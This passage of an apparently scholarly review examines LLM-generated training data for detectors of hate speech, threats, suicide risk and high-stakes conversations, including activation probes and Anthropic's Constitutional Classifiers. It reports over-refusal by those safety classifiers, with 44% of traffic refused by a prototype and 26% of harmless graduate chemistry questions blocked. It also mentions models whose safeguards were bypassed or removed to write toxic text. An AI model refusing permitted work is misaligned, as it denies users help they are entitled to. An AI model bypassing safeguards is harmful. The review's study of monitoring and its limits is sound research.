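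Generated text could also make a classifier much worse. On HateXplain, a dataset that sorts hate speech partly by the group it targets, GPT-4.1's text lowered BERT's hate-F1 from 34.6 to 26.0. The researchers attribute the drop to generated text that toned down the hate speech. In one of their examples, the GPT-4o sentence closest to a post attacking Muslims was about letting Muslim women take part in politics. Text from Mistral, which has lighter moderation, raised the score on the same dataset to 36.1.

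ToxiGAN uses a language model only to write harmless examples and trains a separate small neural network to generate text for each harmful category. The training alternates between moving each network's output away from the harmless examples and making that output harder for a second network to distinguish from real posts. The output is often a string of unnatural fragments, but ToxiGAN had the best average of all the augmentation methods. This suggests that, for this purpose, broken text with the right vocabulary is more useful than fluent text with the wrong content.

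However, the result with BERT was slightly better than with all the real data, and on the Twitter dataset back-translation beat the full real data by 3.7 points. Reworded posts can't contain more information about hate speech than new real ones, so some of these gains probably reflect chance or how the classifiers trained.

### Threats and extremism in game chat

Pulipaka (2026), in *PSK@EEUCA 2026*, tested augmentation on much rarer categories in a competition to sort chat messages from the game World of Tanks into six classes. The 42,959 training messages included 60 threats and 24 extremist messages. Pulipaka fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with class weights and added paraphrases of messages from the rarer toxic classes. Generating messages directly had produced generic ones that didn't match the short, slang-heavy chat.

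The best result came when paraphrases made up 5% of the training data, including 64 paraphrases of threats and 36 of extremist messages. Macro-F1 on the test set rose from 0.597 to 0.623, and the final system came fourth out of 35 teams. Pulipaka concludes that 5% is a narrow optimum, because smaller shares have too little effect and shares of 7% or more lead to overfitting to synthetic patterns.

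The scores don't support an optimum as precise as 5%. They were 0.504 with 2% paraphrases, 0.551 with 3%, 0.465 with 7%, 0.585 with 10% and 0.534 with 15%. If overfitting set in above 5%, the score should not drop by 0.16 at 7% and then recover most of that loss at 10%. On the validation data, the model without paraphrases did better than the one with 5% (0.655 against 0.627), so adding them improved only the test score.

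The test set's 5,375 messages also include only 8 threats and 3 extremist messages, yet each class counts for a sixth of macro-F1. The final system found three of the eight threats, with seven false alarms, and all three extremist messages, with one false alarm. If it had missed one extremist message, macro-F1 would have fallen by 0.032, more than the gain from the paraphrases.

Repetition may have mattered more than paraphrasing. About 40% of the training messages were exact duplicates of others, and when Pulipaka removed the duplicates, F1 fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Pulipaka suggests they had acted as natural oversampling. But removing them also shortens training and changes how often the classifier sees common phrases, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying either.

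### Medication questions and suicide risk

In *When Curiosity Signals Danger*, Goncharok, Shifman and colleagues (2025) labelled 650 questions about medicines by whether they pointed to a serious risk, such as an accidental double dose. About 100 were critical. Two of them, Apartsin and Aperstein, reported in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) that adding critical questions written by GPT-4.1 improved a classifier based on the same model. On real questions, its macro-F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.85 and its accuracy from 0.87 to 0.89.

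Testing on real questions is a strength, but the two papers' accounts are hard to reconcile. The first reports 650 labelled questions and the later one reports 5,000. If 650 is right, a test set of one fifth of the data has 130 questions, about 20 of them critical, and the rise in accuracy amounts to two or three questions. The first paper also reports that GPT-4.1 received a few examples in its prompt and no training, so it is unclear how the generated questions were used with it.

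Apartsin and Aperstein's scores for the best classifier, BioBERT, are another problem. They report an accuracy of 0.92 and a macro-F1 of 0.90, but if about 15% of the test questions were critical, a classifier with that accuracy could reach a macro-F1 of at most 0.88, even if it missed none of them. Either critical questions were more common in the test set than in the labelled data, or the reported F1 is a different kind of average.

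In *Hierarchical Dual-Head Model for Suicide Risk Assessment via MentalRoBERTa*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) sorted sequences of Reddit posts into four levels of suicide risk. The highest level, which covers suicide attempts, had 348 of the 7,383 samples. A language model wrote three variants of each post at that level, with instructions to preserve the despair and severity and to invent no details. Macro-F1 rose from 0.354 to 0.510.

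The paraphrases may have contributed little to that improvement. The team also added 3,722 real sequences from a Reddit forum about suicide, which several language models had labelled by vote, and measured the effect of both additions together. They scored the second classifier by cross-validation on the enlarged dataset, so the two classifiers were tested on different texts. Some of the new test texts were paraphrases, which can be easier to classify, as they may have been in Timoneda's test of synthetic imputation.

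Leakage is also a risk. If a sample and its three paraphrases are assigned to five folds at random, each of the four texts has a 99% chance of having at least one of the others in its training folds. Yang and colleagues don't mention keeping the variants together. If they split them across folds, the effect would be the same as running SMOTE before the split.

### Missing baselines

The next table compares the results, with all scores multiplied by 100. The column for simpler methods gives the best result from copying, SMOTE, simple edits, back-translation or small paraphrasing models.

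| Study | Real examples in the rarest class | Classifier | Test set | Nothing added | Best simpler method | Language-model text | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piedboeuf and Langlais, average score | 2–5 | BERT | Five public test sets | 51.1 | 51.1 | 60.7 | Average of 15 runs |
| Schindler and Ruz, macro-F1 | 10–50 | Linear, on embeddings | Seven public test sets | SMOTE + 0.6 | SMOTE | SMOTE + 2.6 | 95% interval for the gain: 2.0 to 3.3 |
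| Inoshita, 28 emotions, macro-F1 | As few as 3 | DistilBERT | 5,427 comments | 18.2 | 29.2 | 28.1 | Standard deviation 0.1 to 2.2 |
| *ToxiGAN*, hate-F1 | About 58 | RoBERTa | A tenth of each dataset | 46.4 | 47.3 | 47.9 | Not given |
| Pulipaka, macro-F1 | 24 | Llama 3.1 8B | 5,375 messages, 3 of them extremist | 59.7 | – | 62.3 | Not given |
| Apartsin and Aperstein, macro-F1 | About 80 | GPT-4.1 | About 130 questions | 78 | – | 85 | Not given |
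| Yang and colleagues, macro-F1 | 348 before the split | MentalRoBERTa | Folds that include paraphrases | 35.4 | – | 51.0 | Not given |

The figures for the medication study assume 650 labelled questions. The last three studies, the ones on threats, dangerous questions and suicide risk, did not test a simpler method for comparison. They can't show that an engineer needs a language model, because copying the same messages might have worked as well.

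None of the studies of imbalanced data properly tests the simplest remedies. Pulipaka used class weights with and without paraphrases, and Yang and colleagues used them in their loss function, but neither measured what the weights contributed. No study compares a classifier trained on generated text with an otherwise untreated one whose decision threshold was tuned, or measures whether the added text made the classifier's probabilities less accurate. Pulipaka tried Platt scaling and isotonic regression, but only to raise the score, and neither raised it.

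These omissions matter less in the first two studies in the table. Their classes were equal in size, so class weights would have changed nothing, and the generated text can't have done better just by making the classifier flag a rare class more often. The gains with very few real examples are therefore the most convincing evidence that a language model adds useful information.

With imbalanced data, F1 may improve only because the decision threshold moved, as often happened in the benchmarks on tabular data. Pulipaka's explanation of the best game-chat result suggests that this happened there too. With 5% paraphrases, the model labelled fewer messages as non-toxic (79.0% instead of 79.6%) and more as generally offensive (5.7% instead of 4.9%). Lowering the thresholds for the toxic classes would also have shifted the labels this way. Pulipaka adjusted the decision for offensive messages in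 the final system, which added 0.0002 to macro-F1, but reports no such adjustment for the model trained without paraphrases.

F1 can also hide an improvement. On ToxicChat, the examples that Ilin and colleagues generated improved the ranking but lowered F1. PR-AUC, or recall at a fixed false positive rate, would separate a change in ranking from a shift in the decision threshold, but the main results on hate speech, threats, medication questions and suicide risk are all F1 scores.

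## What distortions does generated text bring into the training set?

Researchers have compared generated texts with real ones because F1 scores don't show what a classifier has learned from generated examples. They found differences in vocabulary, variety, length and the kinds of harm described. A classifier can also learn to recognise machine-written text instead of the harmful category. These are all forms of generator shift, so moving the decision threshold doesn't remove them.

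### A few insults dominate

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had five language models rewrite harmless sentences as toxic ones. They had modified the models not to refuse, so refusals are unlikely to explain the results. They then trained a smaller model to turn toxic sentences back into neutral ones and tested it on toxic sentences written by people. The smaller model rewrites text instead of classifying it, but it still has to recognise what makes a sentence offensive.

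The rewriter scored 0.481 when trained on human-written toxic sentences, on a measure that combines removing toxicity, keeping the meaning and writing fluently. It scored between 0.428 and 0.459 when trained on generated versions of the same dataset, and only 0.322 to 0.362 when the toxic sentences came from negative film reviews.

Pletenev and colleagues blame a narrow vocabulary. The human data contained 390 distinct insults, while the generated sets contained between 293 and 386. Qwen3 32B used one swear word more than 15,000 times, which was 56% of all uses of its five most common insults. In the human data, the most common insult accounted for 42% of uses of the top five.

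Vocabulary explains less of the drop than this suggests. Across the ten generated sets, those with more distinct insults tended to give the rewriter a lower score. The rewriter scored 0.338 with the set that had 386 distinct insults and 0.459 with one that had 310. The large drop with film reviews came mainly from rewrites that lost the original meaning. Not every model repeats itself as much as Qwen3 32B. The top insult of Llama 3 8B made up 41% of its top five, about the same share as in the human data.

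If one swear word appears in most generated hate speech, a classifier trained on that text may give the word too much weight. It would then miss hostile posts without swearing and flag friendly posts that contain the word. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how common the second error can be. The team tested eight existing detectors on 7,838 texts by six language models. Profanity appeared in 17% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful texts and 53% of GPT-4's. Google's Perspective detector wrongly flagged 19% of those GPT-3.5 texts and 54% of those GPT-4 texts. About half of all the non-hateful texts came from models whose safeguards the team had bypassed, which may have encouraged the swearing.

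Remedies for narrow vocabulary have had mixed results. Pletenev and colleagues used a sampling method meant to make the output more varied, but the gap remained. Using a larger model didn't reliably help either. When rewriting the same neutral sentences, the larger Llama 3 model used fewer distinct insults than the smaller one (293 against 342), while the larger Qwen3 model used more (367 against 320). Varying the imaginary speaker helped more. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, speakers from a general-purpose collection produced 3,412 distinct words per 1,000 texts, compared with 2,847 for speakers modelled on posts from the forum 4chan. The 4chan speakers produced hateful text more often, so the team used both kinds.

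### Less variety and a different length

Activation steering changes a language model's internal state while it writes, so that a chosen trait appears more strongly in the text. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) used it in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* to create training examples of four faults: toxicity, flattery of the user, invented facts, and answers that don't match a supplied document. They replaced every real faulty example with a generated one, kept the real acceptable examples, and trained a detector on the result. For comparison, they also trained detectors on faulty examples generated from ordinary prompts.

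Steered data beat prompted data in 41 of 136 settings. The main experiment tried 28 settings for each of four faults, and steering won in 19 for unfaithful answers, 8 for flattery, 2 for invented facts and none for toxicity. The other 12 wins came from 24 further settings for unfaithful answers. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that the best steered data beats prompted data for three of the four faults, but they compared the best of 28 settings with a single prompted run, which gave steering many more chances to win by luck.

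Stronger steering made the fault more obvious but the text less coherent and less varied. Variety fell more across the whole set than within single texts. Each example can therefore look acceptable to a reviewer even though the set repeats a few patterns. A classifier trained on that set is likely to miss other forms of the fault.

Stronger steering also mostly made the smaller model's answers shorter and the larger model's longer. Such changes matter when only one class is generated, because a classifier could separate the classes by length alone. If generated threats have about 60 words and real harmless messages about 12, the classifier could miss a five-word threat and flag a long complaint about a late parcel.

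Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing a steering setting by scoring a sample of its text for success (how clearly it shows the fault), coherence and diversity, then taking the harmonic mean of the three scores. This avoids training a detector for each setting. Success alone was misleading because it correlated negatively with detector quality for both flattery (−0.41) and unfaithful answers (−0.57). The combined score correlated positively with detector quality for every fault, but never above 0.49 in the main experiment. For unfaithful answers, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.27, depending on how the team measured diversity, compared with 0.60 for coherence alone.

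The combined measure did better in the 24 further settings, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.65. It can help an engineer discard poor settings, but not decide whether steering is worth using. For toxicity, it correlated with detector quality even though no steering setting did as well as prompting.

### Missing kinds of harm

Generated text may leave out whole sub-types of the rare class, such as coded or indirect threats. One cause is that generators produce milder text than people do. *ToxiGAN* compared the toxicity of real posts with that of posts from its own generator and from the older SentiGAN. SentiGAN's posts were often milder than the real ones, especially for the dataset whose real posts were already mild. ToxiGAN's posts were at least as toxic as the real ones. That fixes the softening, but a classifier trained on posts more toxic than real ones could learn to detect open abuse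 and miss veiled hostility.

Label checks can remove indirect wording even when a generator writes it. In *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, Casula and Tonelli (2025) added generated posts to a set of 1,000 real ones, keeping a generated post only if a classifier trained on the real posts assigned it the intended label. This removes many mislabelled posts, but also correctly labelled ones that the classifier can't yet recognise.

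For example, suppose 40% of generated threats use coded wording, the same share as real threats in the earlier example. If the checking classifier recognises 90% of plain threats and 30% of coded ones, coded threats make up only 18% of those that pass the check. If only 5% of the generated threats were coded, their share after the check would be under 2%.

Engineers can ask an LLM for examples of a missing sub-type, but only once someone has noticed that it is missing. Zhang and colleagues did this for six newer subjects of hate speech, including vaccines, masks and the war in Ukraine. Some commercial models had missed nearly all the hateful posts on certain subjects, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found only 3% of those about masks. The researchers generated and labelled 540 examples and used them to train three detectors further. F1 on a separate benchmark rose from 61.0% to 76.7% for Llama 3.1 8B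 and by 6.7 and 11.6 points for the two smaller detectors.

### Learning the source instead of the category

If every threat in the training set is generated and every harmless message is real, a classifier can separate them by recognising machine-written text (the source shortcut). Adding a few real threats does little to prevent this. With 100 real threats, 9,800 generated ones and 9,900 real harmless messages, a classifier that flags all machine-written text and nothing else has 99% recall and no false positives on the training data. In real traffic, it would miss every threat that a person wrote unaided.

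The early version of *HaloGuard 1.0* that treated non-Latin script as dangerous had learned a similar shortcut.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* that classifiers pick up traces of machine writing. They tested whether they could tell if someone else's classifier had been trained on generated text. They trained 20 classifiers, half on real text only and half with generated text included, then gave 200 generated texts to the classifier under investigation and compared its confidence with that of their own. Classifiers trained on generated text were usually more confident about such text, so the team could identify them with an average accuracy of 87%, compared with 50% for guessing.

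The tasks were classifying film reviews, news topics and spam, and the generated training text covered every class. Classifiers therefore could not predict a text's class from whether it was generated, and those trained with generated text were about as accurate on real text as those trained only on real text. The experiment shows that classifiers learn features specific to generated text, but it does not show that they use these features as a shortcut. They probably would if the features identified the harmful class, since they learn them even when they are useless for the task.

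Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that hate speech detectors adapt to machine writing too. The team trained four existing detectors further on generated text. The table shows the change in F1, in percentage points, on the generated texts from *HateBench* and on three benchmarks of human-written posts.

| Detector | Generated texts | Human-written posts, average |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +11.4 | +2.0 |
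| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +9.0 | +0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | +8.4 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +4.4 | −0.8 |

Zhang and colleagues report that all four detectors improved significantly on average, but most of that improvement came from the generated benchmark. The gain may be larger there partly because the training texts and the benchmark cover the same 34 identity groups. The source shortcut can't explain the larger gain, because both the hateful and the non-hateful training texts were generated.

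### Remedies for the source shortcut

Generating both classes removes the shortcut only if all the training text is generated. Suppose an engineer combines 5,000 generated threats, 5,000 generated harmless messages and 9,900 real harmless messages. Half of the generated texts are threats, but none of the real ones are, so the classifier can still learn that human-written text is safe. That signal would disappear completely only if threats made up the same share of the real texts as of the generated ones. An engineer with only 100 real threats could get closer to that balance by giving them a higher weight or using fewer real harmless messages.

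Mixing real text into every class also helps. Wu and colleagues tested classifiers on 200 real texts instead of generated ones, and could identify classifiers trained entirely on generated text 93% of the time. This fell to 68% for classifiers trained on a mixture, so they behaved much more like classifiers trained only on real text. However, they were still unusually confident on generated text.

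Another remedy is to use several generators, so that no single style marks the harmful class. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the language model DeBERTa on different selections of their data, in which both classes were generated and equal in size. The table gives the average F1 over the four benchmarks.

| Generators | Identity groups | Training texts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 64.5 |
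| 8 | 1 | 2,000 | 70.8 |
| 8 | 34 | 2,000 | 72.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 10,000 | 72.4 |
| 1 | 34 | 10,000 | 74.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 10,000 | 76.4 |
| 8 | 10 | 20,000 | 74.3 |
| 1 | 34 | 51,000 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 34 | 67,000 | 77.6 |

At the same size, using eight generators instead of one raised F1 by 6.3 points with 2,000 texts and by 4.0 with 10,000. The improvement held on all three human-written benchmarks. With all 34 groups and the largest sets, the gain was only 1.1 points, even though the eight-generator set was larger. Mixing generators therefore helps most when the training set is small. But it doesn't hide the source. With full access to the model, Wu and colleagues could still identify classifiers trained on a mixture of real text and text from four generators 89% of the time.

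Engineers can also search for the cues that a classifier uses. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this search in four steps:

1. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each as a small program that checks whether a text contains the pattern.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with one class in two separate parts of the data.
3. Another model edits a pattern out of some texts without changing their meaning. If the classifier then considers the associated class less likely, it was relying on the pattern.
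4. The last layer of the classifier is retrained on a set in which texts with and without the pattern are equally common in each class.

On a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity, this method was 70.1% accurate on the group where it did worst, the same as an existing method that needs the groups to be labelled by hand.

Ravuru and Srivastava used existing datasets, and generated text could cause two difficulties for their method. First, an optional filter discards patterns found in nearly every text of a class, on the assumption that they define the class, so it would also discard a pattern that the generator repeats that often. Second, the last step needs texts of both classes with and without the pattern. If only the threats are generated, there may be no harmless texts with the generator's patterns, and the engineer would have to generate some.

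### When users write with AI

The source shortcut causes different errors when ordinary users write with AI. A classifier that treats machine-written style as a sign of harm would flag harmless messages that a chatbot had drafted or polished. Suppose that, at 0.04% prevalence, the classifier has 90% recall and flags 0.1% of harmless messages written without AI and 5% of those written with AI. If nobody used AI, its precision would be about 26%. If one harmless message in five involved AI, precision would fall to about 3%.

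*On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) argues that human writing is likely to become more like that of language models, and that some people change their wording to avoid tools that detect AI text. A classifier that relies on style could therefore get worse even if people express threats the same way as before. Adding generated harmless texts to the training set should help by teaching the classifier that machine-written style doesn't indicate harm.

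Detectors built for human writing can also have trouble with AI-written text. In the test by Shen and colleagues, Perspective had an F1 of 0.878 on text by GPT-3.5 and 0.621 on text by GPT-4. These scores are not fully comparable, because 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful and only 31% of the GPT-4 texts were. But Perspective also had a higher false positive rate on harmless texts from GPT-4 than on those from GPT-3.5, and that rate doesn't depend on the mix. Both models are old, so detectors need testing on text from the models people currently use.

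### Groups and dialects

Hate speech datasets cover some targets far better than others. In HateXplain, the three most frequent target groups account for 44.4% of labelled posts and the ten least frequent for 2.7%, according to Zhang and colleagues. Casula and Tonelli tested whether generated posts can fill such gaps.

They started with 1,000 real posts and added up to 30,000 generated ones. When the prompts named a target, they divided the generated posts equally among seven kinds of target. The table gives F1 for hateful posts by target, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five runs. The last row uses Llama 3.1 8B with prompts that named the target and included three real examples.

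| Training data | Gender | Race | Origin | Sexuality | Religion | Disability | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts only | 63.5 | 69.6 | 49.7 | 75.6 | 48.5 | 69.8 | 54.5 |
| Plus copies | 65.2 | 74.0 | 56.8 | 78.7 | 57.1 | 73.2 | 55.5 |
| Plus Easy Data Augmentation | 68.7 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 80.6 | 60.1 | 79.9 | 58.9 |
| Plus text by Llama | 67.8 | 76.7 | 57.8 | 80.1 | 58.9 | 77.4 | 62.0 |

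Easy Data Augmentation, which makes simple word edits, beat every kind of generated text for every target except age. Its lead over Llama's text was small compared with the variation between runs. The lead was much larger on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that name particular groups. The edits gave an F1 between 40 and 64 there, depending on the group, while no generated text gave more than 46 for any group.

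Annotators judged that only 36% to 72% of the generated texts were about the group named in the prompt, depending on the model and method. Realism mattered surprisingly little to performance. Annotators found no realistic texts among those they checked from one version of T5, a small older model, yet adding its output raised overall F1 from 65.2 to 70.0, about as much as adding Llama's did. Some of the benefit of generated text may therefore have little to do with what it says about a group.

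An earlier version of the study, *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2024), found that combining simple edits with generated text tended to work best. The edits keep the vocabulary of real posts, and the generated text adds new content.

Zhang and colleagues argue that generating text about many groups works better than concentrating on the groups a detector handles worst. For 12 such groups, a small model's average F1 was 28.1% without training, 55.6% after training on roughly 2,000 texts about the group being tested, and 79.9% after training on texts about all 34 groups. But the set covering all groups had about 67,000 texts, so the gain may come from its size. In the comparison of generators, increasing the number of groups from 5 to 34 while keeping the training set the same size raised F1 by only 2.3 points. The 12-group test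 also used generated text, so it doesn't show how much detection would improve on real posts about these groups.

These results concern the groups that posts attack. The source shortcut raises a different problem, which concerns the writers' dialect. If the real harmless messages include a dialect that the generator never uses in its threats, the classifier can learn to treat that dialect as a sign of safety and miss threats written in it. If the generator uses the dialect mainly for hostile characters, the classifier may flag harmless messages from its speakers. Generating harmless and harmful texts in the same dialects should reduce both errors, but only if the generator writes each dialect as its speakers do. Measuring recall and the false positive rate separately for each dialect would show whether this worked.

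## Do detectors trained wholly on generated text work on real conversations?

When a training set mixes real and generated examples, it is hard to tell how much a classifier learned from each. Three research projects avoided this problem by training detectors without any real examples of the target category and then testing them on existing datasets or user traffic.

### Activation probes

Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) in a text into a list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. It resembles a linear classifier on sentence embeddings, but it adds almost no computation because the model already computes the activations to answer the user.

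McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which gives 8,192 numbers per token. Their preferred design learns two lists of weights. One, $\theta_v$, scores how strongly a token's activations $a_s$ point to the target category, and the other, $\theta_q$, decides how much that token counts:

$$\text{score} = \sum_s w_s\,(\theta_v \cdot a_s), \qquad w_s = \frac{e^{\theta_q \cdot a_s}}{\sum_r e^{\theta_q \cdot a_r}}.$$

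The probe has only about 16,000 learned weights, so everything else it needs to recognise danger must already be in the language model's activations. This is the main reason to expect a probe trained on generated text to work on real text.

### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. At first they simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, but the results relied too much on particular words, so the team switched to a longer procedure:

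1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given subject, type of user and type of harm. In one pair, a teacher discovers that a chemical plant is dumping waste, and another teacher runs a school compost project.
2. For each situation, GPT-4o wrote something a person might say or ask, in a set tone, length, style and language. The prompt asked for the two messages in a pair to be as similar as their situations allowed.
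3. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message and its own confidence from 1 to 10. The team dropped messages with middling stakes or low confidence.
4. The team trained a classifier on word counts alone and removed messages containing the words it relied on too heavily, such as "minor" and "trivial".

About 8,000 messages remained after the filter, and some giveaway words survived. The word-count classifier was 88.9% accurate on the training data, though it is unclear whether that was before or after the filter. The finished probe flagged a question about using "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the team deleted "emergency". Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reprint a pair of messages, one asking about the risk of a dam failing and the other asking what to include in a park.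 These differ in subject as well as stakes, and the first contains the phrase "Lives are at stake".

The probes still transferred fairly well. Their average ROC-AUC was 0.916 on six outside datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on new text from the same generator. The six datasets were chatbot conversations, medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and tool-use conversations that were themselves generated. A word-frequency classifier trained on the same messages as the probes did much worse, so the probes had learned more than giveaway words. Llama-3.3-70B did slightly better than its own probe when asked to classify each conversation, but the probe needed much less computation.

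At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model detector detected 55%. About 30% of the probe's flags would be correct if 1% of conversations were high-stakes, but only 4% would be correct if 0.1% were. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter, with a model that uses more compute checking what they flag.

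The tests were also easier than real traffic because the team had removed the conversations that GPT-4o rated ambiguous. Each test set was half high-stakes, but that balance doesn't affect ROC-AUC. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may partly have learned how GPT-4o in particular labels high stakes. When team members labelled about 20 conversations from each dataset, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. Agreement was lowest on the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, at 75% with GPT-4o and 58% with each other.

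Many errors involved kinds of text missing from the training set, whose generated examples were all single, self-contained messages. On social media posts, the probes wrongly flagged short remarks without context, such as "What's the schedule?". In tool-use conversations, they missed cases where the setting made a routine request important, such as supplying a stock price to a financial company.

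### How many examples, and of how many kinds?

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) studied how the need for generated examples varies across three targets: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The tests used 6,462 conversations from fourteen distributions, four of them from McKenzie and colleagues.

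Four language models wrote the training conversations. A general prompt gave them a definition and one example, and a detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the tests. The table shows the ROC-AUC of probes on Gemma-3-27B, averaged over the four generators. The last column is for probes trained on examples from the test distributions.

| Target | 590 examples, general prompt | 10 examples, detailed prompt | 80 examples, detailed prompt | 590 examples, detailed prompt | Examples from the test distributions |
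|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful replies | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | At least 0.98 |
| Following instructions | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Checkervarty counts a probe as saturated once doubling the training set no longer raises ROC-AUC by more than 0.01. With detailed prompts, probes saturated at 110 to 170 examples for high-stakes situations and 110 to 350 for harmful replies. For instruction-following, probes trained on text from two of the generators saturated at 350 examples, while those trained on text from the other two were still improving at 590.

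One possible explanation is that the instruction-following tests covered six kinds of conversation and the others only four. Checkervarty devised a coverage test to check this. Each generated conversation was written to match one of the test distributions, which defined its kind. For each kind, the coverage test compares probes trained on only that kind, on the whole set, and on the whole set without that kind. It measures each probe's half-gain size, which is the number of examples the probe needs to make half of its total improvement.

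If the kinds can replace one another, the whole set should have about the same half-gain size as the set with only the matching kind. If they can't and there are six kinds, the whole set should need about six times as many examples, because only a sixth of them are useful. The table gives medians for generated conversations, except in the last row.

| | High-stakes | Harmful replies | Following instructions |
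|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, matching kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Half-gain size, whole set | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Improvement that remains without the matching kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| ROC-AUC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| The same, with examples from the test sources | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Each kind is about equally easy to learn on its own, but the targets differ in how much learning one kind helps with the rest. A probe that has learned to recognise danger in surgical notes can also recognise much of it in chatbot conversations. But a needless refusal has little in common with a reply that answers an earlier question again, although both fail to follow the instruction. On a logarithmic scale, this lack of transfer accounts for 79% of the extra data that instruction-following needs, or 66% when the examples come from the test sources.

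An engineer can estimate the need for data from generated text alone. If $K$ is the number of kinds and $T$ is the ROC-AUC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others, the whole set should need about

$$1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as a single kind. With six kinds and $T = 0.80$, the multiplier is 3. The measured median for instruction-following was 6.3, so the estimate was about half of what it should have been. With examples from the test sources, the formula gave 5.1 and the measured value was 4.7. Generated conversations of different kinds are apparently more alike than the ones they imitate, perhaps because the same model wrote them all. An engineer with only generated text could therefore underestimate how many examples to generate.

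Generating more text also doesn't correct the generator's errors. As more matching generated examples were added, probes levelled off at a median ROC-AUC of 0.84 for instruction-following and about 0.95 for the other two targets. They approached 0.99 to 1.00 on every distribution when given enough matching examples from the test sources.

Detection of harmful replies was worst on a test that contrasts ordinary chatbot conversations with people's attempts to provoke harmful ones. Even with 590 generated examples, the average ROC-AUC was only 0.74. For the two generators that allowed a comparison, the probe improved 3.6 times as much when Checkervarty left out the conversations written to imitate this test.

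All fourteen test distributions are balanced. Language models labelled them, and people checked 30–40% of the labels for harmful replies and instruction-following. Many of the conversations are also constructed. In one instruction-following test, for example, the bad replies are refusals written from a template. The study is therefore better evidence about which targets need more data than about how a probe would perform on live traffic.

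### Generating a classifier from a written policy

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built detectors to screen conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They started from a constitution, a written list of harmful and harmless categories. In the chemical weapons version, the harmful categories include acquiring, producing and dispersing the most dangerous chemicals. The harmless ones include household products, school chemistry, unrelated subjects such as gardening, and other kinds of harm, such as phishing, that this classifier should ignore.

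A model without safety training wrote questions and answers for each category. Another model filtered out refusals, and the team then translated and paraphrased the texts to vary them. They added harmless text collected from contractors, but no user conversations. They fine-tuned one language model to classify users' messages and another to classify Claude's replies as it writes them.

The team was able to measure false positives on user traffic without labelling it because requests for help with chemical weapons are so rare that almost every flag in a random sample must be wrong. An early prototype, built for a broader policy on weapons, refused about 44% of Claude's traffic. For the chemical weapons classifiers, the team greatly expanded the list of harmless categories, used more training data and reset the thresholds. On 5,000 random conversations, these classifiers raised the refusal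 rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes this increase in refusals as not statistically significant. But the classifiers can only add refusals, so only the size of the increase is uncertain. With 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 0.55% of conversations.

The average also hides large differences between subjects:

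| Harmless text | Share blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT logs | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from the exam benchmark MMLU | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from the graduate-level benchmark GPQA | 26% |

The conversation figures exclude conversations that Claude itself refused. A language model picked out the 1,000 chemistry conversations, and the team set the thresholds using other WildChat conversations, so the 3.4% may be somewhat too low for other users.

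Sharma and colleagues attribute the high false positive rate on GPQA to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry. Larger classifiers had lower false positive rates on both benchmarks at the same detection rate for harmful text. Gaps in the training text probably also contributed. The harmless chemistry categories are mostly about school, home and industry, while the harmful ones include synthesis and purification. A graduate-level question about synthesis may therefore look more like the harmful examples than any of the harmless ones.

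Two of the team's other results support this explanation. Including text from the harmless categories improved detection by more than 40% under a fixed limit on false positives, even though the training set already contained the contractors' harmless text. In early experiments, adding categories that a previous version had wrongly refused reduced false positives. Adding graduate-level chemistry and repeating the GPQA test would show how much each cause matters, but the team didn't report doing this.

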